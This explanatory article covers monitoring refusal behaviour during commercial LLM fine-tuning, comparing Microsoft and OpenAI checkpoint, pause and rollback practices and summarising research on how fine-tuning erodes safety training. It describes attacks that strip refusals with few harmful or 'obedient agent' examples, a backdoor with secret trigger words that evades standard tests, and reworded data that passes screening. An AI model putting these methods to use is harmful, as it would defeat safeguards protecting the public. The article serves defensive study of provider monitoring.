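# Monitoring safety during a fine-tuning run, and halting or rolling back the job

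## Fine-tuning jobs, checkpoints and refusal measurements

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a particular style or make it better at one kind of task. Several companies sell this as a service in which a customer uploads examples, the provider trains its own model on them, and the customer gets access to the result. These models have already gone through safety training, which teaches them, among other things, to decline requests for help with crime or violence. Fine-tuning can weaken that training, sometimes within a few updates, and can do so even when the customer's data is entirely harmless. A provider can check for this during the job by testing copies of the partly trained model. If the tests show that safety has weakened, the provider can stop the job or give the customer an earlier copy.

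### One small job, from upload to deployment

Suppose a bicycle shop wants a chat assistant that answers the way its staff do. It pairs 1,000 old customer questions with good replies and uploads them as a text file with one example per line. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50, so 1,000 is plenty. According to *Jobs*, OpenAI's technical reference for fine-tuning, the service then validates the file, queues the job, runs it, and marks it as succeeded, failed or cancelled.

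While the job runs, the provider's computers process the examples in groups of four, called batches. For each batch, they compare the model's predictions with the example replies and then slightly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Each such update is called a step. A full pass through the shop's 1,000 examples, called an epoch, takes 250 steps. The shop orders three epochs, so the job has 750 steps.

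Each adjustment aims to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example replies:

loss = − Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is a customer's question, aᵢ the reply the shop wants, and sᵢ the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The provider's original weights are θ, and training searches for the change Δθ that makes the sum smallest. If the model gives the next word of an example reply a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. If the shop's file has no refusals in it, no term of the loss rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests.

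The shop may also upload examples that the provider leaves out of training. The loss on these is the validation loss. When training loss keeps falling while validation loss rises, the model is probably memorizing the shop's emails instead of learning to answer new ones. This is called overfitting.

Many jobs use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. LoRA represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of rank 16 together hold about 131,000, or 0.8 per cent as many. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, note that training less than 1 per cent of a model's parameters typically brings large gains on the customer's task.

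The provider periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. OpenAI's service saves one at the end of every epoch, so the shop's job produces copies at steps 250, 500 and 750, each a working model. The guide presents them as a remedy for overfitting. If the model was at its best after the first epoch, the customer can use that version. Safety testing also requires these copies. When the job succeeds, the shop receives a model name, and the assistant goes live once the shop puts that name in the requests its website sends to the provider.

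OpenAI is closing this service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* dates the notice to developers 7 May 2026. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer quoting the company's email gave 6 January 2027 as the last day existing active customers can run training jobs. Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

### Why safety needs watching at all

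In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 0613), through the company's paid service, and Meta's openly available Llama-2-7b-Chat. They first used ten training examples, each a harmful request followed by a harmful answer. Five epochs of training cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, and afterwards GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 88.8 per cent of test requests, up from 1.8 per cent.

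The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had not simply memorized ten bad answers. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, interprets the result to mean that fine-tuning removed "many of the safety guardrails" and exposed behaviour the models could already produce.

Qi and colleagues then tried milder data. One set of ten examples contained no harmful content but taught the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to begin its answers to ordinary questions by promising to obey. They also used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, after removing safety-related examples. The table gives the share of 330 harmful test requests that drew a fully harmful answer, before and after fine-tuning. The starting values vary because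 each data set came with its own system prompt.

| Training data | Epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (about 50,000 examples) | 1 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (about 15,000 examples) | 1 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

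For Llama-2, the batch size was ten, so five epochs on ten examples took five steps. LoRA gave no protection either. After training on 100 harmful examples, the Llama-2 figure was 80.6 per cent with LoRA and 80.0 per cent when all weights were trained.

The harmful-data result has held up, and *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists ten other papers that also found that a few harmful examples can undo safety training. The harmless-data result now looks less uniform, and an earlier checkpoint is not always safer than a later one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five ordinary data sets and tested them after every epoch with 1,840 harmful questions. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first and second epochs and then rarer again. By the end of training on school mathematics problems, Qwen-3-4B's rate of harmful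 answers had fallen from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Qi and colleagues' results may show the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 31.8 per cent of requests after one epoch of Alpaca but 23.0 per cent after five. They suspected that overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests too.

### Measuring refusals at a checkpoint

To test a checkpoint, the provider sends it a fixed list of harmful requests. A judge, which may be another model or a simple rule, labels each answer as a refusal, safe or harmful. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Harmful compliance means that the model gives the harmful help requested. Many papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests counted as answered, but they count in different ways, so an ASR is hard to interpret without its counting rule.

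Qi and colleagues wrote 30 requests for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. They minimized the randomness in the models' answers and kept the system prompt the same before and after training, so that a change in the score would reflect a change in the weights. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model does exactly what the user wanted), using the policy, the request and a scoring guide. The table above counts only answers that scored 5, so it is a strict measure of harm. When the researchers reduced the scores to harmful or not harmful, agreement with human labels was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

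Checking answers against a list of phrases takes much less compute than using a judge model. This rule counts an answer as a refusal if it contains "I'm sorry", "As an" or another stock phrase of refusal, and otherwise counts the request as answered. For example, a model asked for a fake restaurant review in a test might reply, "I'm sorry to hear business is slow! Try this: 'Best dumplings in town. We come every Friday.'" The phrase rule would record a refusal because the answer contains "I'm sorry". A judge model that reads the whole answer would record harmful compliance because the answer includes the fake review.

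The phrase rule can also count a harmless answer as harmful. Asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one concluding that no such link exists. The rule counted the article as harmful because it contained no stock refusal phrase, while GPT-4 gave it the safest score. Errors like these can shift the overall harmfulness rate. After one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the phrase rule counted 44.6 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers as harmful, while the GPT-4 judge counted 31.8 per cent.

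Fine-tuning a model can cause a judge model to misclassify its answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions, where the correct output is a single letter. Some of the tuned models then answered safety questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of those meaningless answers unsafe. A provider that halted the job because of those labels would have been acting on a false alarm.

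The choice of test requests matters about as much as the choice of judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, and its rate of harmful answers ended well below where it started on one set of questions but above it on another. A provider can compare step 250 with step 500 more reliably by fixing the requests, the judge and the generation settings before the job starts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly recommends testing every fine-tuned update against a stable set of prompts, as software engineers rerun old tests after each change to a program.

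### Before, during and after the run

A provider can check the customer's data before training, the checkpoints during training, or the finished model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts attacks and defences by the same three phases.

Checking the data can prevent a bad job from starting, but in 2023 it worked poorly. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17 of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful training requests and 21 of the 100 answers, and the screening built into the fine-tuning service flagged none. The GPT-4 judge caught all 100, so better screening would have helped. But neither GPT-4 nor any other tool they tried flagged the "obedient agent" examples, and ordinary data such as Alpaca contains nothing to flag. The outcome also depends on the training settings. Training Llama-2 on the same Alpaca examples produced a harmful-answer rate of 16.1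 per cent at the recommended settings and 46.4 per cent with smaller batches and a higher learning rate.

A test of the finished model avoids that difficulty because it measures the model the customer will use. But by then the provider has used all the compute, and if the model fails, the options are unattractive: withhold it or repeat the safety training. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of hosted fine-tuning, gives two reasons why providers usually avoid repeating the training. Safety data sets are large, so training on them again for every customer is too expensive, and the extra training may undo some of the fine-tuning the customer paid for.

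Testing during the run can save compute. If the bicycle shop's model fails at step 250 and the provider ends the job there, the provider saves the compute for the remaining 500 of the 750 steps, minus the compute used for testing. Testing checkpoints also shows roughly when the change began. A pass at step 250 and a failure at step 500 place it in the second epoch. With tests every 50 steps in the first epoch, a failure that first appears at step 150 would point to the 200 examples the model had trained on since step 100, although earlier examples may have contributed. The provider can also roll back to the last checkpoint that passed. Only the compute saving requires testing while the job runs. For the other two benefits, the provider must save checkpoints during the run but can test them later.

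How often the provider saves checkpoints therefore matters. The shop's first checkpoint comes at step 250, while Llama-2 lost half its refusals in five steps when every example was harmful. Ten harmful examples among 990 harmless ones might reduce refusals more slowly, but a provider that checks once an epoch could still miss the whole decline. But when GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on the "obedient agent" examples in separate jobs of different lengths, it gave fully harmful answers to 7.3 per cent of requests after three epochs, 49.1 per cent after five and 87.3 per cent after ten. This suggests that a well-timed test could have caught the change early.

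Tests of both checkpoints and finished models can miss harmful behaviour that depends on secret words in the prompt. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose requests all ended in the same three nonsense words, mixed with 100 examples of ordinary refusals. The model gave fully harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of requests on the standard test, and to 63.3 per cent when the three words were added. Testing more often does not help when a customer hides behaviour this way, because the provider does not know the secret words at any step.

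### Halting, pausing and rolling back

A provider that finds a problem mid-run can halt the job, ending it before its planned last step. It can also pause the job so that it can resume from a saved checkpoint, perhaps while a person reads the worrying answers. A rollback replaces the latest checkpoint with an earlier one, either as the model the customer uses or as the starting point for more training. In the shop's case, ending the job at step 500 is a halt, and serving the model from step 250 afterwards is a rollback. Commercial services offer the basic controls. OpenAI's interface has separate commands to cancel, pause and resume a job, and the *Fine-tuning quickstart* from Together AI, a company that hosts open models, explains how to continue training from a chosen step of an earlier job.

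Whether it is worth monitoring a fine-tuning run, and halting it or rolling it back, depends on how early a loss of refusals becomes visible and whether it appears first in the model's answers, the loss curve or the weights. It also depends on how much compute the tests use, how often they would stop a harmless job, and how much of the customer's task the model has learned by the last safe checkpoint. Most of the evidence on these points comes from open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters that researchers trained themselves, so conclusions about the larger models behind commercial services are partly extrapolation.

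## How Microsoft and OpenAI check and serve checkpoints

Microsoft and OpenAI both screen a customer's data before a fine-tuning job and test the finished model for safety before the customer can use it. During the job, the only safety tests they document happen after a pause, and the customer normally decides whether to pause. If nobody pauses the job, the tests won't reveal an unsafe model until after the last step, and by then the service may have discarded every safe checkpoint.

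### Microsoft Foundry, from upload to release

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers fine-tuning for several OpenAI models and a few open ones, such as Llama-3.3-70B. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the service first checks a file like the bicycle shop's for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hateful or unfair content, and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity level, the job fails before training starts. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job, and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft does not publish the severity level or let customers change it. The document covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so the details may differ for newer models.

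According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the service saves a checkpoint at the end of each epoch. If the customer leaves the batch size on automatic, Microsoft sets it to 0.2 per cent of the training examples, up to a maximum of 256. The shop's batches would then hold two examples, and those for a file of 100,000 examples would hold 200, but an epoch would take 500 steps in both cases. On this setting, anyone with between 500 and 128,000 examples gets a checkpoint about every 500 steps, which is more than enough steps for the kind of rapid loss of safety that Qi and colleagues saw.

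While the job runs, the customer can watch the training loss and the token accuracy, which is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts correctly. At the end of each epoch, the service calculates the same two measures on the validation data. These measures show how well the model fits the customer's examples, not how it responds to harmful requests.

The customer can pause a running job once it has completed at least one step. Microsoft suggests pausing when the metrics are not converging or the model is learning too slowly. When a job is paused, Microsoft also runs its safety evaluations on the partly trained model, and once they are complete the customer has a checkpoint to deploy. The customer can also resume the job. The bicycle shop could therefore pause at step 100 and find out whether its model still passed, four-fifths of an epoch before the first regular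 checkpoint. It is unclear whether a customer can resume a job if the paused checkpoint fails the evaluations.

Customers can pause fine-tuning jobs on Foundry only for OpenAI's models, not for others such as Llama or Qwen. Microsoft first offered pausing for reasoning models and extended it to other OpenAI models in August 2025, according to Muralidharan's *What’s New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (2025), a post on the company's blog. Billing stops while the job is paused.

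After the last step, Microsoft evaluates the finished model by simulating a conversation with it and measuring how often its answers contain the same four kinds of harmful content. If the rate is too high in any category, the customer cannot deploy the model and gets a message naming the category. Microsoft does not publish these thresholds either. It saves only whether the model can be deployed.

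This kind of evaluation can miss harmful behaviour outside its categories. Qi and colleagues' test requests included malware and fraud, and a model can explain either without any violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm, so a model that had stopped refusing such requests could pass. A pass-or-fail verdict also doesn't show gradual change. If the threshold for violence were 5 per cent, a model whose rate had risen from 1 to 4 per cent would get the same verdict as one that had stayed at 1. A customer who paused the job twice, and whose checkpoints both passed, would not know that safety was declining.

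Once the job has finished, the customer can deploy the final model or the checkpoint from either of the two epochs before it. For OpenAI models, the customer can also set the model to deploy automatically when training succeeds. Microsoft charges by the hour for each deployed model, even an idle one, so keeping an older checkpoint live as a fallback costs money. Foundry deletes a deployment after 15 days without use but keeps the model, so the customer can deploy it again.

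### OpenAI's checkpoints and safety checks

In a supervised job, which trains on example answers, each of OpenAI's epoch-end checkpoints comes with a short record. In OpenAI's example, the checkpoint from step 2,000 has a validation loss of 0.134 and a validation token accuracy of 0.874. The few other optional fields in OpenAI's reference are also losses, accuracies or step numbers, so the record has no refusal rate or other safety score.

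OpenAI also tells customers to wait until a job has succeeded before they look for its checkpoints. A customer following these instructions could not test the checkpoint from epoch one while epoch two was running.

OpenAI runs its own safety test after a fine-tuning job finishes. The test covers 13 categories, including threats, hate, propaganda, self-harm instructions and sexual content involving minors. One category, "illicit", covers advice on how to commit illegal acts such as shoplifting, so the test should catch some harmful answers that fall outside Microsoft's four categories. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. Customers can see the results in the job's event log. OpenAI does not publish the thresholds or the number of test requests, and it advises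 customers to run their own evaluations as well.

OpenAI describes safety checks on "the resulting model" but does not state whether it also tests the checkpoints from earlier epochs, which customers can serve too. If safety dips and then recovers, as in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, the final model might pass even though a checkpoint from epoch two would have failed.

In at least one OpenAI fine-tuning job, the safety test began only when training was over. A customer who was fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini posted the job's event log on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. The job started at 15:31. The log gives the same time, 16:18:34, for a checkpoint at step 873, a checkpoint at step 1,746, the finished model and the start of the safety test, which evaluated the model against OpenAI's usage policies.

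In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which may be a program or another model. The model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, when a customer pauses a job, OpenAI saves a snapshot of the model and puts it through the normal safety screening. The customer can then use the snapshot like any other fine-tuned model, or resume training from it.

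OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of training for o4-mini and excludes safety evaluations from the bill. In the guide's example, a job with four hours of training and a final 30-minute safety evaluation costs $400. A customer who paused every hour would pay the same for training but would wait considerably longer for the result if each test also took 30 minutes.

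OpenAI is restricting fine-tuning in stages and will stop accepting new jobs on 6 January 2027. Since 7 May 2026, organizations that had never used fine-tuning have been unable to create jobs. On 2 July, OpenAI extended the restriction to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Reinforcement fine-tuning will probably end earlier, because OpenAI plans to shut down o4-mini, the only model that supports it, on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's Evals platform, which many customers would have used to test their own models, becomes read-only on 31 October. Microsoft still lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning, so its procedure will matter more for customers who want to fine-tune OpenAI models after OpenAI's cut-off.

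### A ten-epoch job that becomes unsafe in epoch two

OpenAI keeps checkpoints from only the last three epochs of a supervised job, and Foundry offers the three most recent versions. For the shop's three-epoch job, that includes every epoch's checkpoint. But some jobs are longer, such as a ten-epoch example in OpenAI's guide.

Suppose a model is still safe after the first epoch of a ten-epoch job but becomes unsafe in the second. When the job finishes, only the checkpoints from epochs eight, nine and ten remain. Unless the model has become safer again since epoch two, all three are unsafe and the customer has to start over. A test at the end of epoch two would have saved the compute for the last eight epochs, and the checkpoint from epoch one would still have existed.

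If a model becomes unsafe during a job of n epochs and does not recover, a safe checkpoint remains at the end only if the change came in epoch n − 1 or epoch n. For a ten-epoch job, that means epoch nine or ten. If the model becomes unsafe in the first epoch, no epoch-end checkpoint is safe, however many the provider keeps.

During reinforcement fine-tuning, the service tests the model on validation prompts at intervals, and OpenAI saves a checkpoint each time. It instead keeps the three checkpoints with the highest average validation score, whichever part of the run they come from. An early, safe checkpoint could survive, but scores generally rise during a successful run, so later checkpoints will usually displace it. The scores come from the customer's own grader. If the grader measures only how well the model does the customer's task, the service may discard a safe checkpoint in favour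 of an unsafe one that does the task slightly better.

Customers can partly get around these limits by splitting a long job into shorter ones. Both companies accept a fine-tuned model as the starting point for another job, although Microsoft does so only for OpenAI's models. A customer could replace one ten-epoch job with five two-epoch jobs. Each job would end with a safety test, and its two checkpoints would be within the limit of three. In the case above, the first job would fail its test after two epochs, and the customer might still be able to use the checkpoint from epoch one. Five short jobs would probably produce a slightly different model from one long job, because each new job is likely to restart the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the updates during training.

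Pausing after epoch one is simpler. The snapshot from a paused reinforcement job becomes a separate model, so the customer should be able to return to it later. But the customer has no safety score to help decide when to pause, and loss and accuracy alone would give no particular reason to do so in epoch two.

### Customers' reports of failed safety tests

Neither company's documentation gives the share of jobs that fail a safety test. Customers have described individual cases on OpenAI's forum, but their accounts are hard to verify.

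A forum report from October 2025, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, describes a GPT-4.1-mini model that failed OpenAI's safety test after a customer fine-tuned it on questions about data analysis paired with plans for answering them. The customer then reran an older job whose model had passed, using the same data, random seed and settings, and the new model failed too. According to a reply, OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again", and the customer might need to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job. The reply did not explain what had gone wrong.

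The most likely explanation is a fault or change in OpenAI's test, given the reply and the harmless subject of the data. The model may instead have been close to a threshold, with small differences between the two runs pushing it over. The customer could not have told whether the model or the test had changed, because OpenAI does not publish scores. A provider that halted jobs on such a verdict would sometimes halt them by mistake, and would have more chances to do so if it ran the test several times per job.

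The GPT-4.1-mini job with the event log failed for a different reason. Its training had finished, but the evaluation "refusals_v3" hit an internal error. OpenAI's system retried the evaluation and marked the whole job as failed after the third attempt. Other customers replied that they had seen the same failure with unrelated data. The evaluation's name suggests that OpenAI tests refusals directly and has revised the test at least twice.

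A commenter in that thread advised customers to train with a system prompt specific to their application, so that the model would still refuse in OpenAI's tests. The advice makes sense for an honest customer who wants to limit side effects. But if a model's refusals have weakened mainly under the customer's system prompt, a test without that prompt may miss the change. The commenter also warned that the initial screening could reject a training file with added examples of refusals, because those examples contain harmful requests.

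A model can be blocked even if its training data passes screening. *This fine-tuned model was blocked* describes a customer who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without trouble. The customer then used direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the same 1,000 answers as the preferred ones. The files passed screening, but OpenAI blocked the model at the end of the job.

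Other customers complained about the screening itself. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer reported that OpenAI had begun to reject data it had previously accepted. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer had run a data set through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very sensitive setting and found nothing. The fine-tuning service still rejected the file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but accepted it for GPT-3.5. These rejections came before training, so the customers lost time but used little or no compute.

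### Automatic stops during training

Both services can automatically intervene in a running job, but the documented triggers are cost and technical failure. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, Foundry pauses a reinforcement job once training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint or resume the job with no further spending limit.

OpenAI's system can fall back to an earlier checkpoint when a job crashes. In an example from the OpenAI billing guide, a reinforcement job saves a checkpoint at step 5 and fails at step 8 with an internal error. The service evaluates the checkpoint from step 5, delivers it as the finished model and marks the job as succeeded. The customer pays for the two hours of training up to step 5 but not for the hour lost after it. A provider could use much the same automatic rollback after a failed safety test.

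No known Microsoft or OpenAI document describes automatically halting a job because the model has become less safe, and no known customer report describes either company stopping a reinforcement job partway through on policy grounds. Either company may run undisclosed tests during training.

Customers who use reinforcement fine-tuning can come closer to monitoring safety themselves. Microsoft's Foundry creates an evaluation for each job and shows the customer the prompts, the model's answers and the grades at each checkpoint while the job is running. A customer could add harmful requests to the validation prompts and have the grader reward refusals. But OpenAI screens validation data as well as training data, so its service might reject the file. The same grader also guides training, so a badly written rule about refusals could teach the model to refuse ordinary requests.

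The billing rules determine who would save money from an early halt. Microsoft does not charge for a training run if the finished model fails Microsoft's safety evaluation, so Microsoft bears the cost of every step after the model became unsafe. OpenAI's billing guide for reinforcement jobs includes no such exemption. When a customer cancels a job, Together AI charges for the completed steps and refunds the rest, according to its *Understanding refunds when canceling fine-tuning jobs*. A customer whose model became unsafe early in a ten-epoch job could therefore recover most of the price by cancelling, but would first have to notice the problem.

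## How soon refusals fail on harmful and on ordinary data

How quickly a model stops refusing harmful requests depends heavily on its training data. When researchers trained a model on ten harmful examples, its refusals had begun to fall by the first checkpoint they tested. With ordinary data, one model hardly changed in 1,000 steps, another declined slowly and then collapsed several epochs into the run, and others became less safe in the first two epochs and then recovered. A test at the end of each epoch would have caught most of these changes in time, but probably not the effect of one set of harmless but unusually worded examples, which removed nearly all of a model's refusals soon after the first epoch.

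### Ten harmful examples

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples and tested it at the start and at five later checkpoints. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully by the test set's standard. In their main results, the ASR and the refusal rate add up to 100 per cent, so in practice they seem to have counted any answer that was not a refusal as harmful.

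They also looked for signs of the change inside the model. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Earlier research had linked refusals to a few directions in the space of these numbers. If a request moves the hidden state along those directions, the model tends to refuse. Asif and Amiri located the refusal directions in the original model and then tracked four quantities on harmful requests:

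- Alignment is the share of the hidden state's length that lies along the original refusal directions. If h is the hidden state and Ph is the part of it along those directions, alignment is ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖.
- Refusal strength is the length ‖Ph‖ itself, on a scale where the original model scores 1.
- Drift is how far the refusal directions have themselves moved. The researchers locate them again at each checkpoint, average the cosines of the angles between the old and new directions, and subtract the average from 1. A drift of 0 means that nothing has moved.
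- Interference is the share of a training update's effect on the hidden state that falls along the refusal directions. A high value means that training is changing the part of the model that produces refusals.

| Checkpoint | ASR | Alignment | Refusal strength | Drift | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 11% | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 17% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
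| 400 | 23% | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 700 | 31% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 41% | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The checkpoint numbers are presumably steps. By checkpoint 100, all four internal measures and the model's answers had changed, and the changes may have begun at any point in those first 100 steps. The measurements therefore don't show that a provider would see a problem in the internal measures before seeing it in the answers.

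The internal measures were somewhat further along, though. At checkpoint 100, alignment had completed 21 per cent of its total fall, and the ASR 12 per cent of its total rise. At checkpoint 400 the figures were 64 and 47 per cent. The internal measures may also give a clearer early signal. On a test of 100 requests, a rise in ASR from 7 to 11 per cent is four extra answers, about one standard error, and could easily be chance. On the 520 requests of AdvBench, a widely used test set, the same rise is about 21 extra answers, a little over two standard errors. A provider can measure alignment while the model reads a request, before it writes anything, so testing more requests takes relatively little compute.

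The internal measures can work as an alarm only if they change when refusals weaken and stay still when they don't. Asif and Amiri's results offer some evidence that they do. They repeated the run with a penalty that discouraged changes along the refusal directions, and a drift of 0.07 went with an ASR of 10 per cent, close to the 11 per cent in the run without the penalty. But both runs used the same model, and these checkpoint measurements don't show how much drift a harmless job would cause. The choice of layer also matters. Of the five they measured, the 16th changed most, with a final drift of 0.31, compared with 0.21 in the eighth.

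Refusals may fail sooner with other training methods. The last row of the table corresponds to Asif and Amiri's results for representation fine-tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small edits to its hidden states. With LoRA, which commercial services are more likely to use, the ASR reached 69 to 75 per cent, depending on the test set. It is unclear how early in the LoRA run refusals began to fall.

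### Ordinary instructions over 1,000 steps

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, ran jobs much like the bicycle shop's. They used LoRA to train models on 1,000 examples in batches of four, which also makes 250 steps per epoch. They followed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 1,000 steps, or four epochs. They measured ASR with the phrase rule and also had a version of Google's Gemini score each answer on Qi and colleagues' harm scale of 1 to 5.

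Fine-tuning on a cleaned version of Alpaca had almost no effect on safety. The average harm score on AdvBench was 1.04 at both step 300 and step 1,000, and the ASR at step 1,000 was 4 per cent. The ASR was 2 per cent after training on 1,000 summaries of chat conversations and 3 per cent after training on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Any signal to halt these jobs would have been a false alarm.

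Asif and Amiri got a much worse result from similar data. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on the same collection of mathematics problems, it answered 34 to 39 per cent of harmful requests. Training on medical questions had nearly the same effect. Both studies in effect counted answers that were not refusals, so the counting method probably doesn't explain the gap. Training settings might explain it, since Qi and colleagues nearly tripled the damage from Alpaca by changing the batch size and learning rate. Asif and Amiri tested these models only after training, so it is unknown when refusals began to fail.

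### Harmless examples that the original model tends to refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues mainly studied a less ordinary kind of harmless data. They reworded Alpaca's instructions to make the original model more likely to refuse them, but kept the original answers. One answer explains how a computer virus differs from a worm, and they reworded its instruction, in rather awkward English, as a request for the differences between "two malicious computer programs". Llama Guard flagged none of the reworded examples, so a provider that used it to screen the file would have accepted it.

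Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 34.2 per cent of the reworded instructions. By step 300, after 1,200 examples (slightly more than one epoch), it refused 1.9 per cent. That drop is harmless in itself, because the instructions are harmless, but the model's ASR on AdvBench had also risen from 1 to 94 per cent. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the average harm score was 2.56 at step 300 and 2.47 at step 1,000, so most of the damage had also happened by step 300. With overtly harmful data, that model's score reached 4.74 by step 300.

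Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that harmful and ordinary data both teach the model to answer rather than refuse. The model starts out inclined to refuse, the training example shows an answer, and training makes that answer more likely. If the model learns answering as a general habit, it answers harmful requests too.

They tested the idea by inserting alarming keywords into ordinary instructions. The original Llama-3.1-8B model refused 91 per cent of instructions with four keywords scattered through them and 94 per cent of those with the same four keywords at the end. After 300 training steps on the scattered version, its ASR was 69 per cent, compared with only 5 per cent after 300 steps on the other version. When the keywords are always at the end, a model can learn to ignore the end without changing how it refuses in general. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap is very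 large.

The keyword experiments also produced temporary changes. In the 3-billion-parameter model, keywords at the end of the instructions made harmful answers more common early in training, but the model had largely recovered by step 300. A provider that tested often and halted at the first bad result would have stopped the job before this recovery.

Mixing in ordinary examples weakened the effect considerably. Wang, Hu and colleagues varied the share of reworded examples in a fixed total of 1,000. At step 1,000 the ASR was 11 per cent when a tenth of the examples were reworded, 15 per cent when half were, 30 per cent at seven-tenths and 72 per cent at nine-tenths. With some intermediate mixtures, the ASR again spiked and then fell partway back. The bicycle shop is unlikely to have a file where nearly every question looks suspicious, but a customer who trains a model to answer questions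 about computer security or medicines might.

A provider could look for such files before training by asking the original model the customer's questions and counting the refusals. The model refused 2 per cent of the questions in one selection of ordinary Alpaca examples, 8 per cent in Qi and colleagues' "obedient agent" data and 98 per cent in the overtly harmful data. The count would be a rough guide at best, because the keywords at the end of instructions caused many refusals but little lasting damage.

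### A slow decline over ten epochs

Ordinary data can also do damage that takes much longer to appear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. With batches of eight, an epoch took 625 steps and all ten took 6,250. They saved a checkpoint every 150 steps and used a low learning rate so that the weights would change smoothly.

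Their aim was to find out whether harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. To get a "danger direction", they trained a copy of the original model on 3,000 unsafe examples and subtracted the original weights from the result. They built a "safety direction" in a similar way from 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. At each step t of the ordinary job, they measured how far the weights had moved along a direction V:

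p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V / ‖V‖⟩

Here θ₀ is the original set of weights and θₜ is the set at step t. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. p is positive if the weights have moved along V and zero if they have moved at right angles to it.

In all six combinations of model and data set, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Each update had a small component in the danger direction, and these components added up over thousands of steps, so no single example had to be harmful.

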